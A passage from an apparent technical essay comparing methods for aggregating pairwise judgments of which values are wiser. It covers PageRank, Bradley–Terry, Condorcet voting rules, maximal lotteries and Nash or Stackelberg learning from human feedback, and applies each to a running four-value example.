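One way to choose between these methods is to compare the simple principles each satisfies. In *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank*, Was and Skibski (2020) prove that PageRank is the only centrality measure that satisfies six such principles. *BallotRank* (2026), a paper on voting, credits an earlier characterisation to Altman and Tennenholtz. Was and Skibski point out that the earlier result covers a simplified score, defined only for networks where you can follow arrows from any point to any other. A moral graph without cycles is never such a network.

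The table restates the six axioms for values, using unnormalised scores.

| Axiom | Meaning for a moral graph | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Node Deletion | Removing a value with no arrows changes no other score. | Yes |
| Edge Deletion | Removing an arrow from Y affects only values that can be reached from Y. | Doubtful, because outside a cycle a loss never lowers the loser's score |
| Edge Multiplication | Copying all the arrows that leave a value the same number of times changes no score. | Not if each arrow is a vote |
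| Edge Swap | If two values have equal scores and equally many outgoing arrows, swapping the ends of two of those arrows changes no score. | Only if support from any two such values is equally relevant |
| Node Redirect | Merging two values whose outgoing arrows are the same adds their scores together and changes no others. | Yes |
| Baseline | A value with no arrows keeps the weight it started with. | Yes, if the developer does not read the weight as evidence |

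Node Redirect is useful when the software misses a duplicate. Suppose C's card appears twice in the cycle with A and B, and restarts are very rare. A and B keep a third each, and the copies of C get a sixth each. A duplicate of D changed the order of the other values under the Borda count, but the duplicate of C doesn't do that here. However, C loses its tie for first place until someone merges the cards.

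Edge Multiplication causes the most trouble. Was and Skibski illustrate it with tennis, where researchers have used PageRank to find the best player in history by drawing an arrow from the loser to the winner of each match. If the top player had lost a thousand times as often to each opponent, the scores would not change, and that player would still rank first. On the web this is a strength, since a page shouldn't gain influence by repeating its links. In a survey, the votes against B could increase tenfold in its comparisons with A, C and D, so that B lost to A by 140 to 6 instead of 14 to 6, and B's score would stay the same.

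*Scoring of Web Pages and Tournaments* (Slutzki and Volij, 2002) draws the same distinction between two older scores. The *invariant* score is PageRank without restarts. In the *fair-bets* score, someone who bets on B collects A's score for each of B's 6 votes over A, C's score for each of its 12 votes over C, and D's score for each of its 19 votes over D, and pays B's score for each of B's 23 losses. The scores are fair when, for every value, the bettor collects as much as they pay. If all pairs have the same number of votes, the fair-bets scores are also the Rank Centrality scores.

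The two methods choose different winners in the running example:

| Method, using all 120 votes | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant score | 0.293 | 0.263 | 0.271 | 0.173 |
| Fair-bets score | 0.308 | 0.312 | 0.273 | 0.107 |

B comes first under fair bets and third under the invariant score. The invariant score is the fair-bets score multiplied by the number of losses and rescaled, so it removes the advantage that B gains from losing least often. Slutzki and Volij recommend the invariant score for web pages, because linking to another page doesn't harm the page that links, and fair bets for contests, where one side's win is the other's loss. One axiom behind fair bets requires that if a player loses k times as often to every opponent, the player's score falls by a factor of k relative to theirs.

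A "wiser than" judgment seems closer to a contest, because the wiser value is meant to make the old one unnecessary. The judgment therefore counts against the old value as well as for the new one, and a method that ignores losses leaves out half of what the participant said. This is a reason to prefer Rank Centrality to PageRank when the developer has votes in both directions.

### Mutual support is not correctness

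The computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied a similar idea to people in a 2014 blog post, *Eigenmorality*. He considered defining a moral person as someone who cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. The definition is circular, but one can compute scores from it by giving everyone the same initial score, rescoring each person based on the scores of those they cooperate with, and repeating until the relative scores stop changing. The result is an *eigenvector*, a set of scores that another round of rescoring changes only in scale. PageRank scores come from the same kind of calculation.

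One objection is that a large group whose members cooperate only with one another will score well, however they treat everyone else. The scores measure agreement within a network, even if its members agree on something false or cruel.

A cycle of values can benefit in the same way. Take two separate groups of three. In one group, the first value leads to the second and the second to a third, which is the wisest of them. In the other, the arrows form a cycle. Under the web version of PageRank, if a value with no support scores 1, the top of the chain scores 1 + 0.85 + 0.85², or 2.57. Every value in the cycle scores 6.67, because the same support keeps coming round. A developer would train on one of the three values that people could not put in order, and pass over the one that they could. Ignoring a cycle's arrows prevents this, and so does having the walker stay at unbeaten values, which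 raises the top of the chain to 17.2. (Fake endorsements could create such a cycle deliberately.)

Unlike Aaronson's scheme, a moral graph ties each arrow to a judgment about a particular story, which other people can read and dispute. But this safeguard only checks individual arrows. If most participants share a blind spot, a centrality measure will spread its effects through the network.

### Tests against Bradley–Terry

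Nobody seems to have compared these methods on values, but they have been tested on other data. Negahban and colleagues simulated comparisons among 400 items from a Bradley–Terry model. Rank Centrality was about as accurate as fitting the model directly, and both improved steadily with more votes. Four older random-walk methods, including one that amounts to PageRank without restarts on vote shares, had errors that persisted however many votes each pair received. Rank Centrality therefore loses little when Bradley–Terry is right, but the simulation assumes that true scores exist, so it can't show how well either method handles cycles.

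They also used a *Washington Post* poll that compared 67 political figures and institutions on who had had the worst year in Washington. When they hid some of the pairs, the rankings from Rank Centrality, Bradley–Terry and the PageRank-like walk changed less than the ranking from the Borda count. This test measures only how stable the rankings are, because nobody knows the correct order.

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested PageRank in *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*. A language model judged which of two research papers was better for about 10,000 pairs, 5 percent of the possible pairs among 634 conference submissions. The researchers combined the judgments in several ways, including PageRank, and compared the rankings with human reviewers' scores.

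| Measure | PageRank | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with reviewers | 0.409 | 0.409 |
| Share of pairs in the right order | 0.645 | 0.645 |
| Precision in the top 20 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| Average over eight measures, relative to the best method | 0.961 | 0.998 |

The methods did equally well over the whole list, but Bradley–Terry did better at the top, the part that matters for choosing a winning value. The size of that advantage is uncertain. Two other ways of estimating the same model scored 0.586 and 0.631 for precision in the top 20, so much of the gap between 0.541 and 0.708 may come from how a few papers were placed.

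PageRank might be expected to help most when data are sparse. Zhou (2020), in *Limits of PageRank-based ranking methods in sports data*, calibrated simulated seasons to results from 18 major leagues. PageRank ranked the teams better than a simple count of wins only when few of the games had been played, and randomness in the results narrowed that range further. The American trial's graph was sparse, but it was also noisy because each arrow had so few votes. A count of wins is also a weaker baseline than Bradley–Terry, which uses indirect comparisons too.

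None of this gives a developer a reason to prefer PageRank to Rank Centrality or Bradley–Terry when individual votes in both directions are available. If the developer has only the arrows, PageRank may be the best option. The developer can then drop each of the weakest values and each of their arrows in turn, recomputing the scores each time to see whether the winner changes. In the running example, dropping any one of D's three arrows breaks the tie, so a winner that appears only when one of them is missing would not be worth training on.

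## Choosing winners with tournament solutions and Condorcet voting rules

Bradley–Terry and PageRank both give each value a single score, and no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. Voting theorists have developed rules that instead choose winners directly from the majority judgments, even when those form a cycle. The rules described here all choose a Condorcet winner if there is one. When there isn't, some return several values, and others use the sizes of the majorities to decide which result in the cycle to override.

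### Rules that use only who won

A *tournament solution* is a rule that takes a tournament and returns a non-empty set of winners. Like PageRank, it ignores the size of each majority. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, in *Tournament Solutions*, a handbook chapter from 2016, survey more than ten of these rules. Three are easy to work out by hand:

- The *top cycle*, the smallest group of values that all beat everything outside it, consists of the values that can reach every other value through a chain of wins.
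- The *uncovered set* uses a stricter test. One value *covers* another if it beats that value and also beats everything that value beats. The uncovered set contains every value that no other value covers. Each member can reach every other value in at most two wins.
- *Copeland's rule* chooses the value with the most wins, or all such values if there is a tie.

In the running example, the top cycle, the uncovered set and Copeland's rule all return A, B and C. These three form the top cycle because they beat one another in a cycle and each beats D. Each also covers D, since D beats nothing. None of the three covers another. For example, A beats B but doesn't cover it, because B beats C and A doesn't. Under Copeland's rule, A, B and C tie with two wins each.

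When A, B and C form a cycle, no tournament solution can distinguish between them. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the pattern of wins unchanged, so a rule that ignores names must treat all three alike.

With other votes, the three rules can pick different winners. Suppose three people rank four other values from wisest to least wise. The first ranks them P > Q > R > S, the second Q > R > S > P, and the third S > P > Q > R. By majority, P beats Q and R, Q beats R and S, R beats S, and S beats P. The top cycle contains all four values, even though all three people put Q above R. The uncovered set excludes R, because Q beats both R and the only value that R beats. Copeland's rule selects only P and Q.

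As Brandt and colleagues report, the uncovered set never includes a value that every voter ranks below the same other value, and any tournament solution with this guarantee must choose its winners from the uncovered set. This guarantee is a good reason to prefer the uncovered set to the top cycle, but it assumes that the same people rank all the values. If different people judge each pair, as in Moral Graph Elicitation, R could lose to Q by 20 to 0 and still remain in the uncovered set because it beats some value that Q doesn't.

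### Rules that use the margins

A rule needs more than the direction of each majority to separate A, B and C. *Weighted tournament solutions*, by Fischer, Hudry and Niedermeier, describes rules that also use the margins. Four such rules choose A in the running example, by different methods.

*Minimax* chooses the value whose worst defeat is the smallest. A's worst defeat is 11–9, C's is 12–8, B's is 14–6 and D's is 19–1, so A wins.

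*Ranked Pairs*, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, builds a ranking from the largest majorities down. It locks in each result unless that result would complete a cycle with those already locked:

1. Lock in B over D (19–1).
2. Lock in A over B and C over D (both 14–6). They don't conflict, so it doesn't matter which comes first.
3. Lock in B over C (12–8). The locked results now put A above B, B above C and C above D.
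4. Drop C over A (11–9), because it would complete a cycle.
5. Lock in A over D (11–9), which agrees with the order so far.

The final ranking is A, B, C, D.

The *Schulze method* compares the strongest chains of wins in each direction between two values. A chain's strength is its narrowest winning margin. The strongest chain from A to C goes through B, with margins of 8 and 4, so its strength is 4. The only chain from C to A that doesn't repeat a value is the direct win, with a strength of 2, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, with chain strengths of 8 and 2, and above D, which has no chain to any other value.

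*Split Cycle*, a newer rule by Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit, disregards the narrowest majority in every cycle. The values left undefeated win. The running example has one cycle, and disregarding C's win over A leaves A undefeated. If several cycles overlap, more than one value can remain undefeated, which makes Split Cycle more cautious than Ranked Pairs.

Minimax can choose an option that loses every comparison, a weakness the other three rules don't share. Suppose A beats B by 16 to 4, B beats C by 15 to 5, C beats A by 14 to 6, and all three beat D by 11 to 9. Minimax chooses D because D's worst defeat is the narrowest. The other three rules choose A.

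Total wins and the Bradley–Terry scores both put B first because of its 19–1 win over D. Ranked Pairs uses that win only to put B above D, so its wide margin can't offset B's 14–6 loss to A.

| Rule | What counts as evidence | Winners in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | Chains of wins of any length | A, B, C |
| Uncovered set | Chains of one or two wins | A, B, C |
| Copeland | The number of opponents beaten | A, B, C |
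| Minimax | The size of a value's worst defeat | A |
| Ranked Pairs | Majorities in order of size, except those that would complete a cycle | A |
| Schulze | The narrowest majority in the strongest chain | A |
| Split Cycle | Every defeat that is not the narrowest in some cycle | A |
| Total wins | Every vote, whoever the opponent | B |

Whether to drop the narrowest majority depends on why the cycle arose. If there is a true order and people sometimes misjudge a pair, the narrowest majority is the most likely to be wrong. *Kemeny's rule* extends this idea by choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes. Here that is A, B, C, D, which contradicts 41 of the 120 votes. If every vote has the same better-than-even chance of being right, this ranking also makes the recorded votes most probable. If C and A are on a par, dropping the 11–9 result loses little, but if each majority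 is right in its own context, dropping any of them discards a correct judgment.

A's win is also fragile. If two of the people who chose A over C had chosen C, C would have beaten A 13–7. The narrowest majority in the cycle would then be B's 12–8 win over C, and all four margin rules would choose C.

When pairs have different numbers of votes, the developer must also decide how to measure the size of a majority. If Ranked Pairs sorts by vote share, a 2–0 result goes ahead of a 19–1 result. If it sorts by the raw difference in votes, a pair can move up just because more people compared it. A better order might start with the majorities that would be least likely if opinion were evenly split. Under an even split, a given value would win at least 14 of 20 votes 5.8 percent of the time and both of two votes 25 percent of the time, so a 14–6 result would go ahead of a 2–0 result.

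### What no rule can guarantee

Three properties come up repeatedly in arguments over which rule to use. A *Condorcet-consistent* rule chooses only the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Under a *monotonic* rule, a winner that gains support remains a winner. Under a rule that is *independent of losing options*, removing a losing value never changes which values win. In a values survey, this last property would keep the result from depending on which losing values happened to get into the pool.

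| Rule | Condorcet-consistent | Monotonic | Independent of losing options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uncovered set | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimax, Ranked Pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total wins | No | Yes | No |

The uncovered set can depend on a losing value. If we add a value T to P, Q, R and S, and T beats Q but loses to the other three, then P covers T, so T is not a winner. But R beats T and Q doesn't, so Q no longer covers R, and R joins the winners. A developer might try to fix this by reapplying the rule to its own winners until none drop out, but Brandt and colleagues warn that the repeated versions of such rules are often not monotonic.

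Under the margin rules, removing a losing value can change the winner, a failure that matters more here. In the running example, Ranked Pairs chooses A. If B leaves the pool, nothing outweighs C's win over A, and C also beats D, so C wins.

Any rule that always names one winner, and follows the majority when only two values remain, can change its winner when a losing value is removed. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the rule chooses A, removing B leaves only A and C, so the winner becomes C. The same problem arises if the rule chooses B or C. The top cycle avoids it by declaring all three winners.

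Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, is a more general result about group rankings. Suppose at least two people each rank at least three options. Arrow looked for a method that turns any possible collection of their rankings into a single group ranking, with ties allowed, and meets three conditions:

- If everyone ranks X above Y, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders those two, and not on where anyone puts other options.
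- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

He proved that no such method exists. Majority comparison meets all three conditions but doesn't always produce a ranking. Total wins and Ranked Pairs produce rankings but let other options affect the order of X and Y. The theorem still applies to a survey that also accepts circular answers from individuals, because the survey's method has to work when everyone's answers are consistent.

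Even given Arrow's theorem, some methods can be better than others, and the conditions may not conflict for the votes people actually cast. For example, if people's rankings follow a common line from left to right and the number of voters is odd, majority comparison meets every condition and yields a ranking. A developer can't count on such a pattern, though. David McGarvey proved in 1953, as Brandt and colleagues describe, that every possible pattern of majorities can come from voters with consistent rankings. For four values, 12 voters are always enough to produce any such pattern.

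*Beyond Arrow* treated performance measures as voters and language models as candidates, and found that majority comparisons were transitive in 93.65 percent of 198,702 cases, compared with 66.64 percent for random rankings. However, the cases overlap heavily, and four of the six measures were versions of accuracy, which naturally agree. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the rate fell to 80.84 percent. A survey on a divisive question is probably more like this mixed set, since respondents don't all care about the same thing.

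Tournament solutions also face a tension between independence of losing options and narrowing the field. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (2020) singles out the *bipartisan set*, which contains every option with a positive chance in a maximal lottery computed from wins alone. It is independent of losing options and keeps on average only half the field in a random tournament. Brandt and colleagues note that no rule with a slightly stronger version of that independence narrows the field further. In the running example, even the bipartisan set contains A, B and C.

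### How much these rules narrow the field

A set of winners is useful only if it excludes some alternatives. In *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, Saile and Suksompong (2018) studied how often the top cycle and the uncovered set exclude any when the results are partly random. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed either that every result was a coin toss or that every favourite had the same chance of losing. Saile and Suksompong let the chance vary from pair to pair, as long as neither side's chance of winning fell below some minimum p.

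As the number of options n grows, the top cycle almost always contains every option if p shrinks more slowly than 1/n. The threshold for the uncovered set is higher, around √(log n / n), so it can exclude options at levels of randomness where the top cycle almost never does. But when Saile and Suksompong simulated 10,000 tournaments of 100 options with a 30 percent chance of an upset, even the uncovered set almost never excluded any.

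One reply is that real data are less random than coin tosses. Brandt and Seedig (2016), in *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions*, point out that real preferences often have a Condorcet winner, which makes the set of winners as small as possible. They examined eleven rules on real data and on more realistic models of voters. Saile and Suksompong report that most of these rules narrowed the field much more than the theory for coin tosses suggests. Mattei and Walsh (2016), in *Empirical Evaluation of Real World Tournaments*, found that results from professional football and tennis don't fit the model in which every favourite has the same chance of losing.

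This reply doesn't fully answer the worry. Saile and Suksompong also simulated a model in which the stronger option's chance of winning grows with the gap in strength. Even when the strongest option was certain to beat the weakest, the rules stopped excluding any options as the number of options grew, because options of similar strength still had nearly even chances against each other.

A values survey adds sampling error to any real disagreement. Suppose 85 values have a true order, and 60 percent of the population favours the wiser value in every pair. With 20 votes on each pair and ties broken at random, the sample majority is wrong 19 percent of the time. The wisest value then has practically no chance of beating all 84 others, and the top cycle would almost certainly contain all 85 values. With 100 votes, the error rate falls to about 2 percent, but the wisest value still beats all the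 others only about 16 percent of the time.

These rules are more useful on a shortlist. If coin tosses decide all six comparisons among four values, one value is a Condorcet winner half the time. In another 12.5 percent of cases, three values form a cycle and each beats the fourth, as in the running example. In the remaining 37.5 percent, the top cycle contains all four values. With ten values, the top cycle contains all of them about 96 percent of the time.

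### Possible and necessary winners

All of these tournament solutions need a result for every pair of values. When some results are missing, a developer can consider every way of completing the tournament. A value is a *possible winner* if it wins in at least one completion, a *necessary winner* if it wins in all of them, and a *necessary loser* if it wins in none.

Suppose nobody had compared C with A in the running example. If A won that comparison, it would be the Condorcet winner. If C won, A, B and C would all be winners under the top cycle, the uncovered set and Copeland's rule. A is therefore a necessary winner, B and C are possible winners, and D is a necessary loser. The developer can exclude D and keep A without collecting another vote.

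Margin rules give a different answer because they depend on the size of the missing majority. If 20 people then compared C with A, under Ranked Pairs C would win with at least 13 votes, and A would win if C got 11 or fewer. At 12–8, C over A would tie with B over C as the narrowest majority in the cycle, so either A or C could win. B can't win in any of these cases, so it is a necessary loser under Ranked Pairs, although it was a possible winner under the top cycle.

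Brandt and colleagues report efficient algorithms for finding the possible winners under the top cycle, the uncovered set and Copeland's rule. On a sparse moral graph, though, the list of possible winners would include nearly every value. Excluding even one of 85 values from the top cycle takes at least 84 results, in which a single value beats all the others or loses to all of them. The American trial had only 100 arrows, so 84 of them would have had to involve the same value. Copeland's rule can exclude a value with fewer results, but that value must have lost at least 43 comparisons. Every value in the trial was therefore almost certainly still a possible winner under these rules. PageRank put one value first in each context anyway, and its scores don't show how many comparisons were missing.

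### The shortest proof that a value won or lost

Necessary winners can also help explain why a value won. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2025) looks for a *minimal support*, a set of comparison results that guarantees the value a place among the winners whatever the other results are. No result can be removed from the set without losing that guarantee. Someone who accepts the results in the set can confirm that the value won without checking the other comparisons.

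In the running example, three results prove that A is in the top cycle: A beats B, A beats D, and B beats C. They also prove that A is in the uncovered set and is a Copeland winner. In general, proving that one of n values is in the top cycle or the uncovered set takes exactly n − 1 results, though finding all the winners can take far more comparisons.

For rules that use vote counts, Contet and colleagues count individual votes. Their formula shows that 42 of the 120 votes prove A a winner under minimax: 11 for A over B, 11 for A over D, 9 for A over C and 11 for B over C. The first three counts give A at least 9 votes in every comparison. B, C and D each have 11 votes against them in one comparison, so none of them gets more than 9 in its worst comparison. Proving that B has the most total wins takes 69 votes, because every vote affects a total.

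These proofs help with auditing, and smaller ones take less work to check. An auditor who wants to check A's place in the top cycle can put three stories to new readers, instead of six, or contact the people who answered those three. But the proof establishes only that A is a winner given the recorded votes. It doesn't show that A is the only winner, and it doesn't protect against a slanted story.

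An auditor should also choose carefully among proofs of the same size. For the top cycle, Contet and colleagues prefer the shortest chain to each opponent, which here means using A's direct win over D. But A won that comparison only 11–9, while the chain from A to B to D relies on majorities of 14–6 and 19–1. If all vote shares were equally likely beforehand and the votes on each pair are independent, there is about a 52 percent chance that all three majorities in the direct proof hold in the population. Replacing A over D with B over D raises that chance to 78 percent. The longer chain is therefore considerably safer, though slightly harder to explain.

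People whose value lost may need an explanation more than those whose value won. In *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026) explain a loss by finding the smallest set of results that makes a value a necessary loser, meaning that it loses whatever the other results are. They cite research showing that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they think the process is fair, and that publishing all the data isn't enough to create trust.

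B's and C's wins over D are enough to explain why D lost under Copeland's rule. They leave D with at most one win, while the four values average one and a half wins across their six comparisons, so some other value must have at least two. B's supporters are likely to be harder to satisfy, since B had the most votes overall. Under minimax, 28 votes are enough to explain B's loss: 14 for A over B, 7 for A over C, and 7 for A over D. They show that B got at most 6 votes in its worst comparison, while A got at least 7 in every comparison.

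Neither paper tested its explanations on people, so it is unclear whether B's supporters would find this one convincing. They might accept every step and still ask why a value's worst comparison should matter more than its total. The explanation assumes the rule, so the developer has to defend the choice of rule separately.

### Whether a trainer can use a set of winners

The most practical objection to tournament solutions is that a winning set of A, B and C doesn't specify how a trainer should make the model answer. This objection is strong with 85 values and a handful of votes per pair, because the set may contain every value. It is weaker on a shortlist, where the training objective could penalise answers that follow D and treat answers that follow A, B or C as equally good. That uses everything the majorities support, but the model's choice among the three would then depend on the rest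 of its training, in which the participants had no say.

A developer who needs one value can apply a second criterion to the set. *Beyond Arrow* recommends a procedure of this kind for comparing language models. The evaluator reports a ranking if the majorities form one, and otherwise looks for a Condorcet winner. If there is none, the evaluator publishes the top cycle with the conflicting results inside it and chooses from it according to the purpose. Someone who cares most about accuracy, for example, would pick the most accurate model in the cycle. Across 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, the majorities formed a ranking on 40 and produced a Condorcet winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, the top cycle was smaller than the full list. The voters were performance measures, so these figures don't predict the results of a values survey, but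 they show that the procedure can usually narrow a list.

Some second criteria do not separate the winners. *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2019) ranks them by how many results would have to change to remove each from the set, but in the running example the number is one for A, B and C. Vote counts do separate them, because once D is out, A has both the most total wins and the smallest worst defeat. These two criteria disagreed while D was in the pool, and their agreement now is a better argument for A than either alone, although two changed answers on C against A could still overturn it.

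A developer can influence the outcome by choosing the criterion, so the criterion should be public before the survey starts. Otherwise, a developer who preferred A could adopt Ranked Pairs after seeing the 120 votes, and one who preferred B could count total wins over all four values.

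## Keeping more than one value: lotteries, contexts and separate models

The voting rules disagreed about which of A, B and C to choose, and each rule overrode some of the votes. A developer can instead keep all three values. The model could follow different values at different times, in different situations or for different users.

### Maximal lotteries

Imagine a game in which two players each secretly pick a value from the running example. The player whose value loses the majority vote pays the other the margin. Someone who always picks A will lose 2 votes a round to an opponent who learns to pick C. Choosing at random can prevent this if the chances are right. A *maximal lottery* is a set of chances that never loses on average, whatever the opponent picks. If M is the table of majority margins, p is a maximal lottery when

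p<sup>T</sup>Mq ≥ 0 for every lottery q.

In the running example, D gets no chance at all, because the other three values all beat it. The chances of those three follow from the margins:

- An opponent who picks A wins 8 votes when the lottery draws B and loses 2 when it draws C. To break even, the lottery has to draw C four times as often as B.
- An opponent who picks C wins 2 votes from A and loses 4 to B, so the lottery has to draw A twice as often as B.

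This gives A a chance of 4/14, B 2/14 and C 8/14. An opponent who picks B also breaks even, and one who picks D loses 7.7 votes a round on average. In any cycle of three, each value's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two.

The lottery gives C 57 percent, although B has the most total wins and Ranked Pairs picks A. B's total includes its 19–1 win over D, which has no effect on the lottery. Ranked Pairs drops C's 11–9 win over A because it is the narrowest in the cycle. The lottery keeps that win. Because only C beats A, and by just 2 votes, C needs a large share to offset A's big win over B.

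So a large share is not a sign of strong support. The next table changes only the vote between C and A.

| Votes for C and A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 11–9 | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| 13–7 | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| 15–5 | 18% | 45% | 36% |

Once C is ahead, more votes for C over A reduce C's share, and most of what it loses goes to B. This is hard to defend as a way of counting judgments about wisdom, since people who call C wiser than A cause the model to use C less.

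The method also has advantages. A Condorcet winner gets the whole lottery, and a duplicate only splits the share of the option it copies (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*). In the running example, adding a second D or removing D leaves the lottery unchanged, but either change alters the order by total wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 theorem that maximal lotteries are the only random rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries.

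The first two rows of the table show the main weakness: changing two answers takes C from 57 percent to zero. The mix of voters matters in the same way. Khalaf and colleagues imagine English and Spanish speakers comparing three language models. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, which forms a cycle. Within each group, every margin is 60 percentage points. With Spanish speakers alone, each model gets a third. If English speakers make up 40 percent of the voters, the majorities still form the same cycle, but model 2's share falls to 9 percent. At 51 percent, model 1 gets everything.

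Their remedy is a *robust lottery*, which maximises the worst result over a range of plausible margins. The range can cover different mixes of voters or uncertainty about the true votes. Suppose the developer in the running example accepts that the population might split 11–9 either way on C and A. The robust lottery then gives A and C half each and drops B. Its expected share of the votes against any single value is 47.5 percent in the worst case, compared with 44 percent for the original lottery and 45 percent for always using A. Khalaf and colleagues also grouped votes by prompt language, using data from LMArena, a website where users compare language models. The ordinary lottery chose one model, while the robust one spread its weight over four. The outcome depends on which groups or errors the developer decides to guard against.

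### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to training. The developer first trains a preference model to predict, for any two answers to a prompt, what share of people would prefer the first. The language model then plays a game against another language model, often a copy of itself. Each produces an answer, and training pushes both toward answers that the preference model predicts will win. The goal is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

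Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is a maximal lottery over answers, as long as people who are indifferent choose at random. But the training objective usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so the result only approximates a maximal lottery.

They tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, using 2,048 artificial comparisons of red, green and blue as favourite colours. They trained one copy with a reward model and the other through self-play. When the simulated preferences formed Condorcet's cycle, the self-play copy named each colour about a third of the time. The reward-trained copy always answered green, which had no more support than the others. In another test, three out of five people ranked blue first, but red had the highest Borda count. The reward-trained copy chose red and the self-play copy chose blue. When the researchers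 removed green, the least popular colour, the reward-trained copy switched to blue.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows that, if no vote is tied, the equilibrium consists of a single answer exactly when that answer is a Condorcet winner. Two players with the same options can each guarantee at least half the votes on average. A model that always gives the same answer falls below half if any other answer beats it. Mixing two answers doesn't help, because an opponent who always gives the better-supported of the two gets more than half. So without a Condorcet winner, the mixture must contain at least three answers.

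Liu and colleagues also prove that the mixture never includes an answer from outside the top cycle. If the top cycle has three members, the mixture includes all of them, but it can leave out some members of a larger one. In one example, four answers form a cycle, and the equilibrium gives three of them a probability of one third each and the fourth a probability of zero. Cycles lower down don't affect the mixture, so a developer who already has a Condorcet winner can ignore cycles among the other values.

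### Errors in the predicted votes

The preference model only estimates what people would say. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that, to find a Condorcet winner, the model only has to get the direction of each majority right. If it predicts 90 percent where the true share is 55 percent, the result is the same. Their proof uses only the winner's own comparisons, so mistakes about which of two losing answers is better don't change the result either.

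This is reassuring about exaggerated majorities, but not about close ones. In the running example, whether A is a Condorcet winner depends on an 11–9 vote that might have gone the other way in the full population. Even a perfect model of the 120 votes would not remove that uncertainty.

Staying inside the top cycle also requires the two predictions for a pair, "X over Y" and "Y over X", to add up to 100 percent. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee this. Suppose a preference model correctly predicts that A, B and C form a cycle and that each beats D, but scores pairs too low. Within the cycle, it gives the winner 55 percent and the loser only 30. It gives D 46 percent against each of the others. Against an equal mix of A, B and C, each of those three then scores (50 + 55 + 30)/3, or 45 percent, but D scores 46. The trained model would always answer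 by D, which loses every comparison. To prevent this, a developer can ask for both predictions and average the first with 100 percent minus the second.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, credit Nash learning with optimal welfare guarantees. Such guarantees limit the average welfare people can lose because the method uses only what they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. This is a reason to use Nash learning when a model serves many people with different tastes. The guarantees are less informative about wisdom, since an unwise answer may please people.

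### A first answer and a reply

Pásztor and colleagues propose an alternative, *Stackelberg learning*, in which the players move in turn. A Leader answers first, then a Follower sees that answer and tries to beat it. Since the Follower will always find the best reply, the Leader does best to choose the answer whose worst defeat is smallest, and gains nothing by choosing at random.

In the running example, the Leader therefore picks A, as minimax did. The Follower replies to A with C, to C with B, and to B with A. If a user keeps asking for another answer, the model presents all three values in three answers. Under the maximal lottery, someone who wants B has only a 37 percent chance of seeing it in three tries. The Leader's choice is still fragile, because it depends on the same narrow vote.

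Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on prompts from a set of 11,826 conversations that people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. According to the preference model, the Leader was about equal to a Nash-trained model, winning 50.3 percent of comparisons. The Follower improved on the Leader's answers 60.5 percent of the time. A second attempt alone doesn't explain this, since the Nash-trained model's revisions of its own answers won only 49 percent of the time. In a larger run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the Follower did better than the Leader on a test of general chat quality but worse on following exact instructions, where it also did worse than the original model.

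The method suits requests for a summary or a story, where people can compare several versions. Someone asking for help with a hard decision may not know which answer to reject, and may keep asking until the model agrees with them.

### Whether chance should settle moral questions

With a lottery, two people who describe the same situation can get advice based on different values. The Christian girl in the American trial's abortion prompt might get one kind of answer today and another if she asks again tomorrow, even though her situation hasn't changed. Pásztor and colleagues object more mildly that randomness is undesirable where people need consistency and reliability.

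Training a model to give a single answer may involve just as much chance as a lottery. The reward-trained copy in the colour experiment settled on green because of random variation in training, and it then gave everyone that answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that an even mix reflects a group with no clear favourite better than an arbitrary choice does. Liu and colleagues add that a single answer can suppress minority views, especially when a prompt asks for an opinion. When the votes give no reason to prefer one value, a separate draw for each user at least avoids giving everyone the same arbitrary answer.

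How well this defence works depends on what caused the cycle. If the values are on a par, no draw produces a worse answer, so a lottery is harmless. If groups hold different consistent rankings, a lottery will pick each of the leading values some of the time. But if someone made a mistake, the lottery will sometimes pick the value that the mistake favoured. If the cycle comes from a hidden change of context, each value suits some situations, and a lottery will often pick the wrong one for the situation even though the right one was available.

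Even for a real conflict, it is hard to call the shares fair. Of the 20 consistent voters described earlier who produce the cycle in the table, nine rank A first, six rank B first and five rank C first. The maximal lottery gives A 29 percent, B 14 percent and C 57 percent, so the value that the fewest voters rank first gets the largest share. Following the first choice of a randomly drawn participant would give 45, 30 and 25 percent, though this requires knowing each person's full ranking. A minority also gets no share when there is a Condorcet winner. For example, if 51 percent prefer one of two values, the lottery always selects that value.

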